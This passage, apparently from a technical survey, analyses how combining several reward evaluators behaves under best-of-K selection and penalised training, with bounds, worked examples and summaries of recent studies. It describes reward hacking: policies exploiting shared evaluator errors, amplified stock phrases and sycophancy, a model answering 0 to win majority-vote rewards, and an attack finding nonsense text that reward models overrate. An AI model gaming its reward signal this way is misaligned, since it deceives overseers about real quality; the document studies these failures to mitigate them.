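| Equal weights | Evaluators of similar accuracy, with few labels | Gives weak evaluators too much influence |
| Best single evaluator | One evaluator is much more accurate and the others mostly repeat its errors | Its own errors are undiluted |

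Pessimistic rules, such as taking the lowest score, belong with the safeguards against shared errors, which none of these weightings can reduce.

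## Predicting what optimisation does to a fused score

Error variance describes how accurate a fused score is on the reference policy's responses. A developer who searches or trains with the score also needs to know how much it will overrate the highest-scoring responses, and whether their true quality will rise at all.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if a score's errors average zero over all responses, they tend to be positive for the responses chosen because they scored highest. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation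 of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by that amount on average.

The disappointment is smaller when the options clearly differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one point apart and 0.07 when they are three points apart. The 0.54 replaces an originally published figure of 0.22, which came from a faulty simulation. Best-of-K selection can fall at the higher end of this range, because one model's answers to the same prompt may be similar in quality.

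A developer can correct for the curse by shrinking the scores. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_q² and v, a response's expected lead in quality is its lead in score times σ_q²/(σ_q² + v). With variances of 1 and 0.8, that factor is 0.56. The correction gives a better estimate of the winner's quality, but it does not change which response wins, because it shrinks every candidate's lead by the same factor.

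The winner's curse is large in some language-model systems. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the system scored four rewrites on a set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

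Hu and Tang also used a normal-error model to predict how much of the winner's measured lead would remain on other questions. Across nine settings, the predicted fraction was off by 0.064 on average, and it was too high where the effects of rewriting had heavy tails. The errors in this experiment came from using few questions, so adding questions reduced them. Scoring a response repeatedly would not reduce a reward model's errors in the same way.

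### A bound for best-of-K selection

Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the curse for a fused score. If the system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the average amount by which the fused score exceeds the winner's quality, leaving out the prompt offset, is at most

√(2v·log K)

The bound assumes that the fused error z is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of exp(λz) must be at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ.

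The proof starts from the fact that the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of exp(λz) over all K candidates. That sum averages at most K·exp(λ²v/2), so taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2·log K/v), which gives the bound.

The candidates do not have to be independent, but they must come from the distribution for which v holds, and the developer must fix the weights beforehand. The bound also covers a search that chooses new candidates based on earlier scores, as long as each new candidate's error still satisfies the condition given the search's full history. Afrin and Shihab say the bound does not cover training in which changes to the policy can break this condition.

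The two evaluators from the previous section, with error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, had a fused variance of 0.8 under the full-covariance weights. If the errors are normal, the bound is 2.1 for K = 16 and 3.0 for K = 256. Diagonal weights give a variance of 1.31, which raises the bound to 2.7 and 3.8 respectively.

The actual overstatement is usually well below the bound. Hu and Tang give the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws as 1.77, whereas √(2·log 16) is 2.35. Choosing the highest score also selects partly for quality. If quality has a variance of 1, the winner of 16 candidates is on average about 1.3 points better than a typical response, and the score with full-covariance weights overstates its quality by about 1.1 points. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 settings with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

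They also show that, on average, the winner is at most 2√(2v·log K) worse than the best of the K candidates. This bound is much looser, and the simulated loss never exceeded 12% of it.

### Penalised training with normal errors

For penalised training, we can calculate the effect of each evaluator's error exactly under simple assumptions. We assume that, for a given prompt, the quality of the reference policy's responses is normally distributed with variance σ_q², and that the evaluators' errors are independent of quality and jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The weights w sum to one.

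The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(score/β), which here is exp(q/β)·exp(wᵀe/β), where e is the column of errors. Before optimisation, the density of the errors is proportional to exp(−eᵀΣ⁻¹e/2). Multiplying it by exp(wᵀe/β) and completing the square gives a density proportional to

exp(−(e − Σw/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − Σw/β) / 2)

This is the original distribution with its average moved from zero to Σw/β. The covariance matrix is unchanged. The same step for quality moves its average up by σ_q²/β. The results are therefore:

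| Quantity | Change under optimisation |
|---|---|
| Average true quality | σ_q²/β |
| Average error of evaluator j | (Σw)_j/β |
| Average fused error | wᵀΣw/β |
| Average fused score | (σ_q² + wᵀΣw)/β |

Evaluator j's bias depends on (Σw)_j, the covariance between its error and the fused error. An evaluator can therefore become biased even if its weight is zero.

At the minimum-variance weights, every entry of Σw equals the fused variance v, so optimisation adds the same bias, v/β, to every evaluator's score. The table below continues the two-evaluator example with a quality variance of 1 and β = 0.5. True quality rises by 2.0 points in every row.

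| Weights | Bias of first evaluator | Bias of second evaluator | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance (4/3, −1/3) | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| First evaluator only (1, 0) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| Diagonal (0.8, 0.2) | 2.24 | 4.16 | 4.62 |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | 2.60 | 5.60 | 6.10 |

The worst weights produce the largest apparent gain during training, so a developer should not choose weights by how much the fused score rises.

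The table also shows how training changes the evaluators' disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of their scores from their mean. If the evaluators have equal offsets, disagreement is 0.45 before training. With diagonal weights, the second evaluator's scores rise 1.92 points more than the first's, and disagreement triples to 1.37. With full-covariance weights, both scores rise by 3.6 points and disagreement stays at 0.45, although each evaluator now overrates the average response by 1.6 points. Disagreement is therefore a poor warning sign for a developer who uses the best weights.

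Keeping an evaluator out of the score does not solve the problem. If the developer trains on only the first evaluator and uses the second as a check, the second evaluator's scores rise by 5.2 points, more than the first's, and seem to confirm the gain. Labels on the optimised policy's responses would reveal the bias if the labellers did not make the same errors.

### What minimum-variance weights still achieve

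Under these assumptions, true quality always rises as β falls, although the fused score exaggerates the improvement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if quality and error are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The weights do not affect the true gain at a fixed β, but they do affect how far the policy has to move to achieve it. In the normal case, the KL divergence from the reference policy is

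D = (σ_q² + wᵀΣw) / (2β²)

so the true gain at a given distance D is

σ_q² · √(2D / (σ_q² + wᵀΣw))

For a given distance from the reference policy, the rise in true quality is largest when wᵀΣw is smallest, so minimum-variance weights give the largest gain. At 3.6 nats, the true gain is 2.00 with full-covariance weights, 1.90 with the first evaluator only, 1.76 with diagonal weights and 1.54 with equal weights. Better weights help, but the best and worst options in the table differ by less than half a point.

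In the normal case, the apparent gain grows with the square root of the distance. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that it can grow no faster if the scores are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy scores eventually rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

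*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces this upper limit with an exact result that does not require normal scores. For the optimal policy π\*,

apparent gain = β × [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*)]

This holds because the logarithm of π\*/π_ref is score/β minus log Z. Its average over the optimal policy's responses is the first divergence, and its average over the reference policy's responses is minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z, so the sum of the two divergences equals the gain in score divided by β. In the example with full-covariance weights, both divergences are 3.6 nats, so the apparent gain is 0.5 × 7.2, or 3.6.

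The formula does not include true quality, so two fused scores that move the policy equally far at the same β produce the same apparent gain, even if one measures quality perfectly and the other is entirely error.

### A rare trait that evaluators overrate

The normal calculation is a good guide to weak optimisation even when errors are not normal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the change in the average of any bounded property g of the responses:

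change in g = Cov(g, exp(score/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses. When β is large, exp(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β, so the change is about Cov(g, score)/β. If g is evaluator j's error and is uncorrelated with quality, this is (Σw)_j/β again. With stronger optimisation, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, and the covariance matrix contains little information about those.

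Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses contain a stock phrase, and every evaluator scores these responses five points too high. The phrase is unrelated to true quality and to the evaluators' other errors, so it adds 25 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.25, to every entry of Σ. At β = 1, the normal formula predicts about 0.25 points of extra bias.

The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(5), or about 148. This raises the odds from 1:99 to about 3:2, so 60% of responses now contain the phrase. The extra bias is 5 × (0.60 − 0.01), or 2.95 points, about twelve times the prediction.

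Combining evaluators helps if only some of them have the flaw. The table shows how common the phrase becomes with three equally weighted evaluators.

| Evaluators that overrate the phrase | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | 22% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| One | 5% | 22% | 89% |

If one evaluator has the flaw, the fused score overrates the phrase by 5/3 points. This affects the phrase exactly as keeping the full five-point error and tripling β would. Averaging therefore delays the problem, and a developer who responds by dividing β by three loses the protection.

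A weight above one enlarges an evaluator's errors. With weights of 4/3 and −1/3, a five-point error in the first evaluator alone becomes an error of 6.7 points in the fused score. At β = 1, the phrase would appear in 89% of responses, compared with 60% if the developer used that evaluator by itself.

The same example shows why the variance alone is not enough for the best-of-K bound. Suppose the candidates are identical in quality and the phrase is the only source of error. With K = 100 and v set to the variance, 0.25, the formula limits the average overstatement to 1.5. But 63% of batches contain at least one response with the phrase, and the system selects such a response whenever there is one, so the actual average is 3.1. The smallest v that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 2.7, about eleven times the variance.

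OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait of this kind in the company's own models. ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, and its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was most common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in those responses as in others.

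When OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the two words, a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored outputs containing the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit of using them also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where that signal did not apply. OpenAI thinks reusing model outputs as training data reinforced the habit. The penalised calculation leaves out both effects, so it could underestimate how far a rewarded trait spreads.

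### Heavy-tailed errors

In the stock-phrase example, the error never exceeds about five points. The problem is worse when errors can be arbitrarily large and extreme values are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. This can happen with no gain in true quality, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart.

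The policy raises its average score by very occasionally producing extremely overrated responses. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score and requires a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, and requires about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a variance of 1, raising their average by 10 points would require at least 50 nats.

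Averaging evaluators does not remove a heavy tail from the errors unless the evaluators' extreme errors cancel. If one evaluator in a panel of ten has heavy-tailed errors, the average does too. Averaging divides that evaluator's errors by ten, but a large enough error still outweighs everything else in the score.

Best-of-K selection is less vulnerable because it can only choose from the K responses it draws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), where θ is 2 for a normal distribution and below 1 for a heavy tail. The largest of K errors grows no faster than (log K)^(1/θ). Increasing K from 16 to 256 doubles log K, which multiplies this bound by about 1.4 if θ is 2 and by 4 if θ is 0.5.

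The available measurements suggest that ordinary reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but the evidence was ambiguous for one model's scores on random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

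These tests cannot rule out extreme scores that a better search would find. Zhang and colleagues' TOMPA attack searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical text that reward models score abnormally high.

Rescaling the scores can also create heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty after raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so it would not affect best-of-K selection with a single evaluator. In training, however, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. They found that penalising Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in the probability of particular responses, prevented the collapse.

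### Errors that depend on quality

Heavy tails are not necessary for true quality to fall. The other possibility is that errors depend on quality. If the two are jointly normal and the fused error has covariance c with quality, the true gain becomes (σ_q² + c)/β. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find the same numerator when the system keeps only responses that score above a threshold m. For large m, and provided that quality varies more than the error, expected quality is approximately

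m · (σ_q² + c) / (σ_q² + V + 2c)

where V is the variance of the fused error. With jointly normal variables, quality can fall only if c is below −σ_q². The fused score would then be negatively correlated with quality even on the reference policy's responses, and a modest number of labels should reveal this. A score that works at first and fails later requires a relationship that changes as scores rise.

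A variation on the stock-phrase example produces this pattern. Suppose the trait lowers true quality by three points but raises every evaluator's score by five, so the error is eight points. The trait still appears in 1% of the reference policy's responses. The rest of the variation in quality is normal with variance 1, and the rest of the fused error is normal with variance 0.8. The table compares the actual change in quality with the change predicted from the covariances, which is 0.85/β.

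| β | Responses with the trait | Apparent gain | Predicted true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 11% | 1.40 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 60% | 4.75 | 0.85 | −0.77 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 8.53 | 1.70 | −0.96 |

The prediction is nearly right for weak optimisation but has the wrong sign by β = 1, even though it uses the exact covariances under the reference policy. If β fell much further, quality in this model would start to rise again, because almost every response would already have the trait and a normal distribution has no upper limit. Real responses may not be able to keep improving in this way.

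Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, can behave like this trait. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation can reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on its strength. Correct answers may score higher on average, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. But if a few sycophantic answers have exceptionally high scores, they dominate exp(score/β) when β is small, so strong optimisation increases it.

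Errors can also limit progress even when they are unbiased at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The evaluator makes errors only on middling responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, and these errors average zero with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors. As the threshold for selection rises, expected quality approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because the best of the middling responses need slightly smaller errors to pass. In either case, further selection cannot push quality beyond the middling range.

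When errors are both heavy-tailed and dependent on quality, optimisation can do more damage than either problem alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues show that selecting on a score with independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors eventually returns expected quality to its original average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly on poor responses, and selection lowers expected quality to its minimum.

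Dependence between errors and quality may also explain why the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest this because the reward models they tested had light tails, but acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have differed. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' own explanation, extremal Goodhart, because a reward model's errors may become related to quality only on unfamiliar responses.

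### What the original covariance can guarantee

Without assumptions about tails or independence, the covariances still guarantee something for small changes in the policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies proxies that have a known correlation r with true reward under the starting policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true gain ≥ [apparent gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r

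Here χ² is the squared ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the reference policy's responses, minus one. The formula splits the score into a part proportional to quality and a remainder uncorrelated with quality, and allows for the largest rise in the remainder that the policy's change could have produced.

For the two-evaluator example with full-covariance weights, r is 0.75. In best-of-K selection, χ² is K²/(2K − 1) − 1. With four candidates and normally distributed scores, the guaranteed gain in quality is 0.37 points, about half the 0.77 points expected if quality and errors are also normal and independent. With 16 candidates, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. For penalised training at β = 0.5, χ² is about 1,300, so the guarantee is useless.

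More accurate measurement on the original responses does not remove this limit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on data from randomised treatments. The treatment with the highest predicted benefit lies where data are sparse, and none of that benefit is real. Testing the model on held-out data does not reveal the problem, because those data come from the same distribution.

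Σ has the same limitation, since it describes the evaluators' errors on one distribution of responses and the optimiser changes that distribution. If the errors are normal, optimisation changes only their averages, so Σ remains correct while the evaluators become biased. In the original stock-phrase example, Σ also becomes wrong. When the phrase's share rises from 1% to 60%, its contribution to every entry of Σ grows from 0.25 to 6.0. A developer still using the old matrix would underestimate both the bias and the variance of the fused score.

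## Updating the weights while the policy is trained

Optimisation makes Σ out of date, so a developer might remeasure the evaluators' errors during training and reset the weights. This helps if optimisation has affected some evaluators more than others. It does not remove an error that all evaluators share, and it can make the weights swing back and forth.

### The update loop

Each round has five steps:

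1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Obtain anchors for some of them.
3. Use the innovations to update the estimate of Σ.
4. Compute new weights.
5. Train the policy on the new fused score, then return to step 1.

Most of the cost is in step 2, and old labels can only partly replace new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains a reward model on its original comparisons but gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write, a technique called importance weighting. Alternating this with policy updates made the reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses and raised the final reward, with no new data. A developer could reweight old measured errors in the same way to update Σ.

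Reweighting the old labels works only while the policy stays close to the reference policy. After reweighting, m labelled responses provide about as much information as m/(1 + χ²) new ones, where χ² is the measure of policy change from the previous section. In the two-evaluator example with full-covariance weights, 2,000 old labels would provide as much information as about 330 new ones at β = 1 and fewer than two at β = 0.5. Reweighting also cannot reveal a flaw in a kind of response that nobody has labelled.

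### Centred and uncentred errors

Σ is centred, so it measures errors from their average and leaves out bias. With normal errors, optimisation changes only the bias, so a developer who re-estimates Σ gets the same weights as before.

The alternative is to average the products of the errors without centring them. This gives a second-moment matrix M, with entries

M_ij = Σ_ij + bias_i × bias_j

Putting M into the weight formula in place of Σ minimises the fused score's mean squared error, which includes its squared bias.

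Prompt offsets make M harder to estimate. Subtracting each evaluator's average error on the current policy's responses to a prompt removes the offset, but it removes the bias too. The developer can instead pair each new response with a reference-policy response to the same prompt, and compute

d_j = (new response's lead on evaluator j) − (new response's lead on the anchor)

The offsets cancel and the errors average to zero under the reference policy, so the average of d_j is the bias that optimisation has created. If the anchor's noise is independent with variance τ², the average of d_i × d_j is M_ij plus the original Σ_ij plus 2τ². The developer subtracts the original Σ but can leave in the 2τ² term, because it does not affect the weights.

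Uncentred errors can still lead to worse weights. For example, if the two evaluators have error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, and training starts with the diagonal weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at β = 0.5, optimisation gives the evaluators biases of 2.24 and 4.16. Applying the general formula to M then changes the weights to 1.89 and −0.89, well past the minimum-variance weights of 1.33 and −0.33. After the next round of training, the formula gives 0.78 and 0.22, and the weights keep alternating in later rounds.

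If the developer starts with the minimum-variance weights, optimisation adds the same bias to every evaluator. The weights remain correct, so the loop leaves them unchanged and does not remove the bias.

### Smoothing and label frequency

If the developer smooths the estimates, the choice of δ, the weight on the newest measurement, is a compromise between noise and delay.

| δ | Rounds for old data to lose half its weight | Remaining noise variance, as a share of one round's | Lag behind a steady change |
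|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 round |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1/19 | 9 rounds |
| 0.01 | 69 | 1/199 | 99 rounds |

The noise figures apply only after many rounds, because if the average starts from a single batch, that batch keeps a large weight early on. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, calculate that after 100 steps with δ = 0.01, the noise variance is still 14% of that of a single batch. Bach and Ghil's setting of 0.001 would be too slow for most training runs.

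A developer can choose δ with a Kalman filter that tracks an evaluator's bias, using the filter's gain as δ. If innovations have a variance of 1.5 and the bias typically changes by 0.1 per round, the gain settles at about 0.30 with 20 labelled responses per round, 0.51 with 80 and 0.74 with 320. This assumes that the bias moves in random directions. Optimisation tends to push it the same way every round, so a somewhat higher gain is safer.

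With a fixed labelling budget, updating the weights more often leaves fewer labels for each update. Small batches often miss rare flaws. If 3% of responses have a flaw, a batch of 20 has a 54% chance of containing no flawed responses, and a batch of 80 has a 9% chance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much old data to keep, but they retrained a single reward model each round instead of reweighting several. In each of four rounds, the latest policy responded to 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared the responses, and Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

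Training on all the comparisons collected so far gave much higher gold scores than training on only the latest ones or on a sample of constant size, perhaps partly because it used more data. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. Restarting each round from the original policy was most robust, since policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

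### A flaw that looks harmless once it is rare

The stock-phrase example from the previous section shows how a flaw can persist even when the loop has perfect anchors. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses contain the phrase, and two of three evaluators overrate those responses by five points. The evaluators' other errors are independent and have a variance of 1. The weights start equal. After each round, the developer sets each evaluator's weight proportional to the inverse of its mean squared error on the current policy's responses, then optimises again from the reference policy with β = 1.

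If a share p of the responses contain the phrase, the flawed evaluators have a mean squared error of 1 + 25p. Their combined weight in the next round is

W = 2 / (3 + 25p)

and the odds of the phrase become exp(5W)/99. For now, the calculation leaves out the bias that optimisation adds to the evaluators' other errors.

| Round | Combined weight of the flawed evaluators | Responses with the phrase |
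|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Eventually | 0.41 | 7% |

After the first round, the phrase is common enough to make the flawed evaluators look inaccurate, so they lose most of their weight. The phrase then becomes rare, so the same evaluators look accurate again and regain much of their weight. The phrase ends up a third as common as it would be with fixed equal weights, but seven times as common as it was originally.

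This loop is an example of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it has to fit. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes a stable model, which fits the data it produces as well as possible, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces. The weights in the last row are stable but not optimal. They give the fused score a mean squared error of 0.74, but fixing the flawed evaluators' combined weight at 0.30 would reduce this to 0.63 and keep the phrase to about 4% of responses.

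A loop may also fail to settle. According to a later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. Stronger optimisation makes responses more sensitive to the weights. For the example at β = 0.25, the table gives the share of responses that contain the phrase under different ways of updating the error estimates.

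| Update rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, latest round only | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Uncentred, latest round only | Over 99.9% | 4% | 99.5% | 4% | 99.5% |
| Uncentred, δ = 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 12% | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Uncentred, δ = 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 64% | 48% | 41% |

Weights based on centred errors fail completely here. Almost every response contains the phrase, so the flawed evaluators' errors are nearly the same each time and vary little more than the sound evaluator's. Uncentred errors reveal the flaw, but using only the latest round makes the share of responses containing the phrase swing between 4% and 99.5%. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a similar problem, in which deploying each new model too eagerly can shift the data so much that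 the process has trouble converging. Smoothing stops the swings but leaves the phrase in about 30% of responses.

The loop is even less stable if the calculation includes the bias in the evaluators' other errors. When the sound evaluator has most of the weight, optimisation exploits its ordinary errors most, so that evaluator also looks less accurate. At β = 1, the phrase's share then eventually alternates between about 5% and 14% instead of settling.

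Old labels help here because they preserve evidence of the flaw. If the developer at β = 1 used the highest mean squared error measured so far for each evaluator, the share would stay at 3% from the second round onwards. But with noisy measurements, this rule would also penalise evaluators whose measured error was once high by chance.

The results depend on restarting each round from the reference policy. If each round instead penalises distance from the previous round's policy, the effects accumulate because the flawed evaluators always keep some weight. At β = 1, the share rises to 22%, 48%, 64%, 75% and 83% over the first five rounds.

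If all three evaluators have the flaw, the phrase's share stays at 60% in every round at β = 1. Good anchors would reveal the problem, but changing the weights would not correct it.

### Adapting to agreement instead of anchors

Without anchors, a developer might give more weight to evaluators that agree with the rest of the panel, which can reverse the effect of the update. Suppose the same three evaluators are now weighted in inverse proportion to their mean squared distance from the fused score. The sound evaluator disagrees with the other two whenever the phrase appears, so its weight falls. At β = 1, the phrase's share rises from 22% to 39%, then 54%, and settles at 58%. The two flawed evaluators end up with almost all the weight, and the panel's measured disagreement falls.

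Majority-vote rewards have a similar effect. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards one, whether or not it is right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that with prolonged training, the reward for agreement suddenly rose while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to give 0 as its final answer to unrelated science questions. Its written reasoning contained the correct answers, but it received the full reward for answering 0 because all its attempts agreed.

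Majority-vote training often works well before it reaches this stage. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why by comparing the policy updates from majority-vote rewards with those from correct answers. On five models, the two kinds of update agreed about as closely as two updates from correct answers on different questions. The majority was often wrong, but its mistakes on different questions pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. Training with correct answers still gave higher accuracy on separate questions.

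The cancellation fails when mistakes follow a pattern. Wilson and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct-or-incorrect labels did not change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length destroyed that direction. The total effect of independent mistakes grows with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful signal eventually grows in proportion to that number. The effect of mistakes that share a direction grows as fast as the signal, so a larger batch does not remove it. Learned reward models favour certain kinds of response on every question, and the updates they produced were measurably worse than those from correct answers.

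### Weights based on correlations between rewards

Several training methods adapt to multiple rewards without measuring errors. *JudgePanel* (2026) sets a target for each reward and gives more weight to rewards whose current average is further below its target. This did better than fixed weights in its experiments. The rule would be risky for combining evaluators, because a low average score could mean either that the responses are poor or that the evaluator is wrong.

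Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, uses a running estimate of the correlations between rewards. The developer first chooses weights to express how much each reward matters. WAS-PO normalises the rewards across the batch, multiplies them by the inverse square root of their correlation matrix, and then applies the weights. The multiplication, called whitening, is meant to prevent variation shared by several rewards from being counted several times.

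Whitening can make a reward count negatively. For two rewards with chosen weights a > b > 0 and a correlation of ρ, the weights that actually apply to the normalised rewards are

v_1 = (a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ))

v_2 = (a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ))

The second weight is negative exactly when

ρ > 2ab/(a² + b²)

With chosen weights of 1 and 0.3, the second weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01.

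Olaleye and colleagues observed this reversal when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. One reward, weighted 1, was for correct answers, and the other, weighted 0.3, was for correct answers in the requested format. The two were almost perfectly correlated at first, so training most strongly encouraged correct answers in the wrong format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500. Accuracy rose to 0.81, compared with 0.86 under GDPO, which normalises each reward within a prompt's group of responses and adds the results.

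Smoothing made the reversal last longer. By step 50 the real correlation had dropped to about 0.41, below the threshold, and the format reward was already down to 0.28. But WAS-PO gave each new batch a weight of only 1%, so its estimate of the correlation was unlikely to fall below 0.55 before step 58.

The method also had mixed results on tool calling, where the model must choose a function and supply its inputs. With three rewards, WAS-PO's weighted training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and it was higher in all seven runs. Accuracy on separate prompts was 0.438 for WAS-PO and 0.446 for GDPO, which is not a significant difference. With four rewards, WAS-PO's training reward was 3.9% higher, but its accuracy on separate prompts was about 0.03 lower in the two runs with recorded results. With two rewards, its training reward was lower than GDPO's. The two methods also normalise rewards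 differently, so whitening may not be the cause of these differences.

WAS-PO uses correlations between the rewards themselves, whereas minimum-variance weights depend on correlations between their errors. Two accurate evaluators have highly correlated scores because both follow true quality. For example, if quality has a variance of 4 and two evaluators have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their scores have a correlation of 0.8 although their errors are uncorrelated. The minimum-variance weights are equal. If a developer chose weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening would change them to 1.27 and −0.30, and the policy would be rewarded for lowering an accurate evaluator's score. Olaleye and colleagues did not test reward models. They advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened.

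*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes RDPO, which also uses whitening. Bai, Liu and colleagues developed it to train LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. RDPO first converts each reward to a scale that limits the effect of outliers, then whitens the rewards that apply to each type of task. It estimates their covariance with a moving average and waits five training steps before using the estimate. It then adds the whitened rewards with equal weights, which avoids the reversal when there are two rewards with equal variance. This is roughly the case for three of its four task types.

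LongCat-Flash improved more with RDPO than with ordinary GRPO on writing and open-ended tasks. On the harder part of ArenaHard, a benchmark of user requests, it scored 49.4% before training, 65.8% after GRPO and 76.1% after RDPO. Results on reasoning and coding were mixed. Bai and colleagues tested whitening separately only on a smaller model. Whitening raised that model's instruction-following score from 78.6 to 81.3, and combining it with the new scale raised the score to 83.6. On creative writing, the combination scored 21.5, lower than either part alone and lower than the untrained model, which scored 30.1.

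*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses correlations more cautiously. It keeps the sum of the rewards but divides it by the square root of the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix, whereas GRPO divides by the total reward's standard deviation. The divisor is √2 for two uncorrelated rewards and 2 for two perfectly correlated ones. Correlation therefore changes the size of the update for each prompt but not the relative weights of the rewards, so it cannot reverse a reward's sign.

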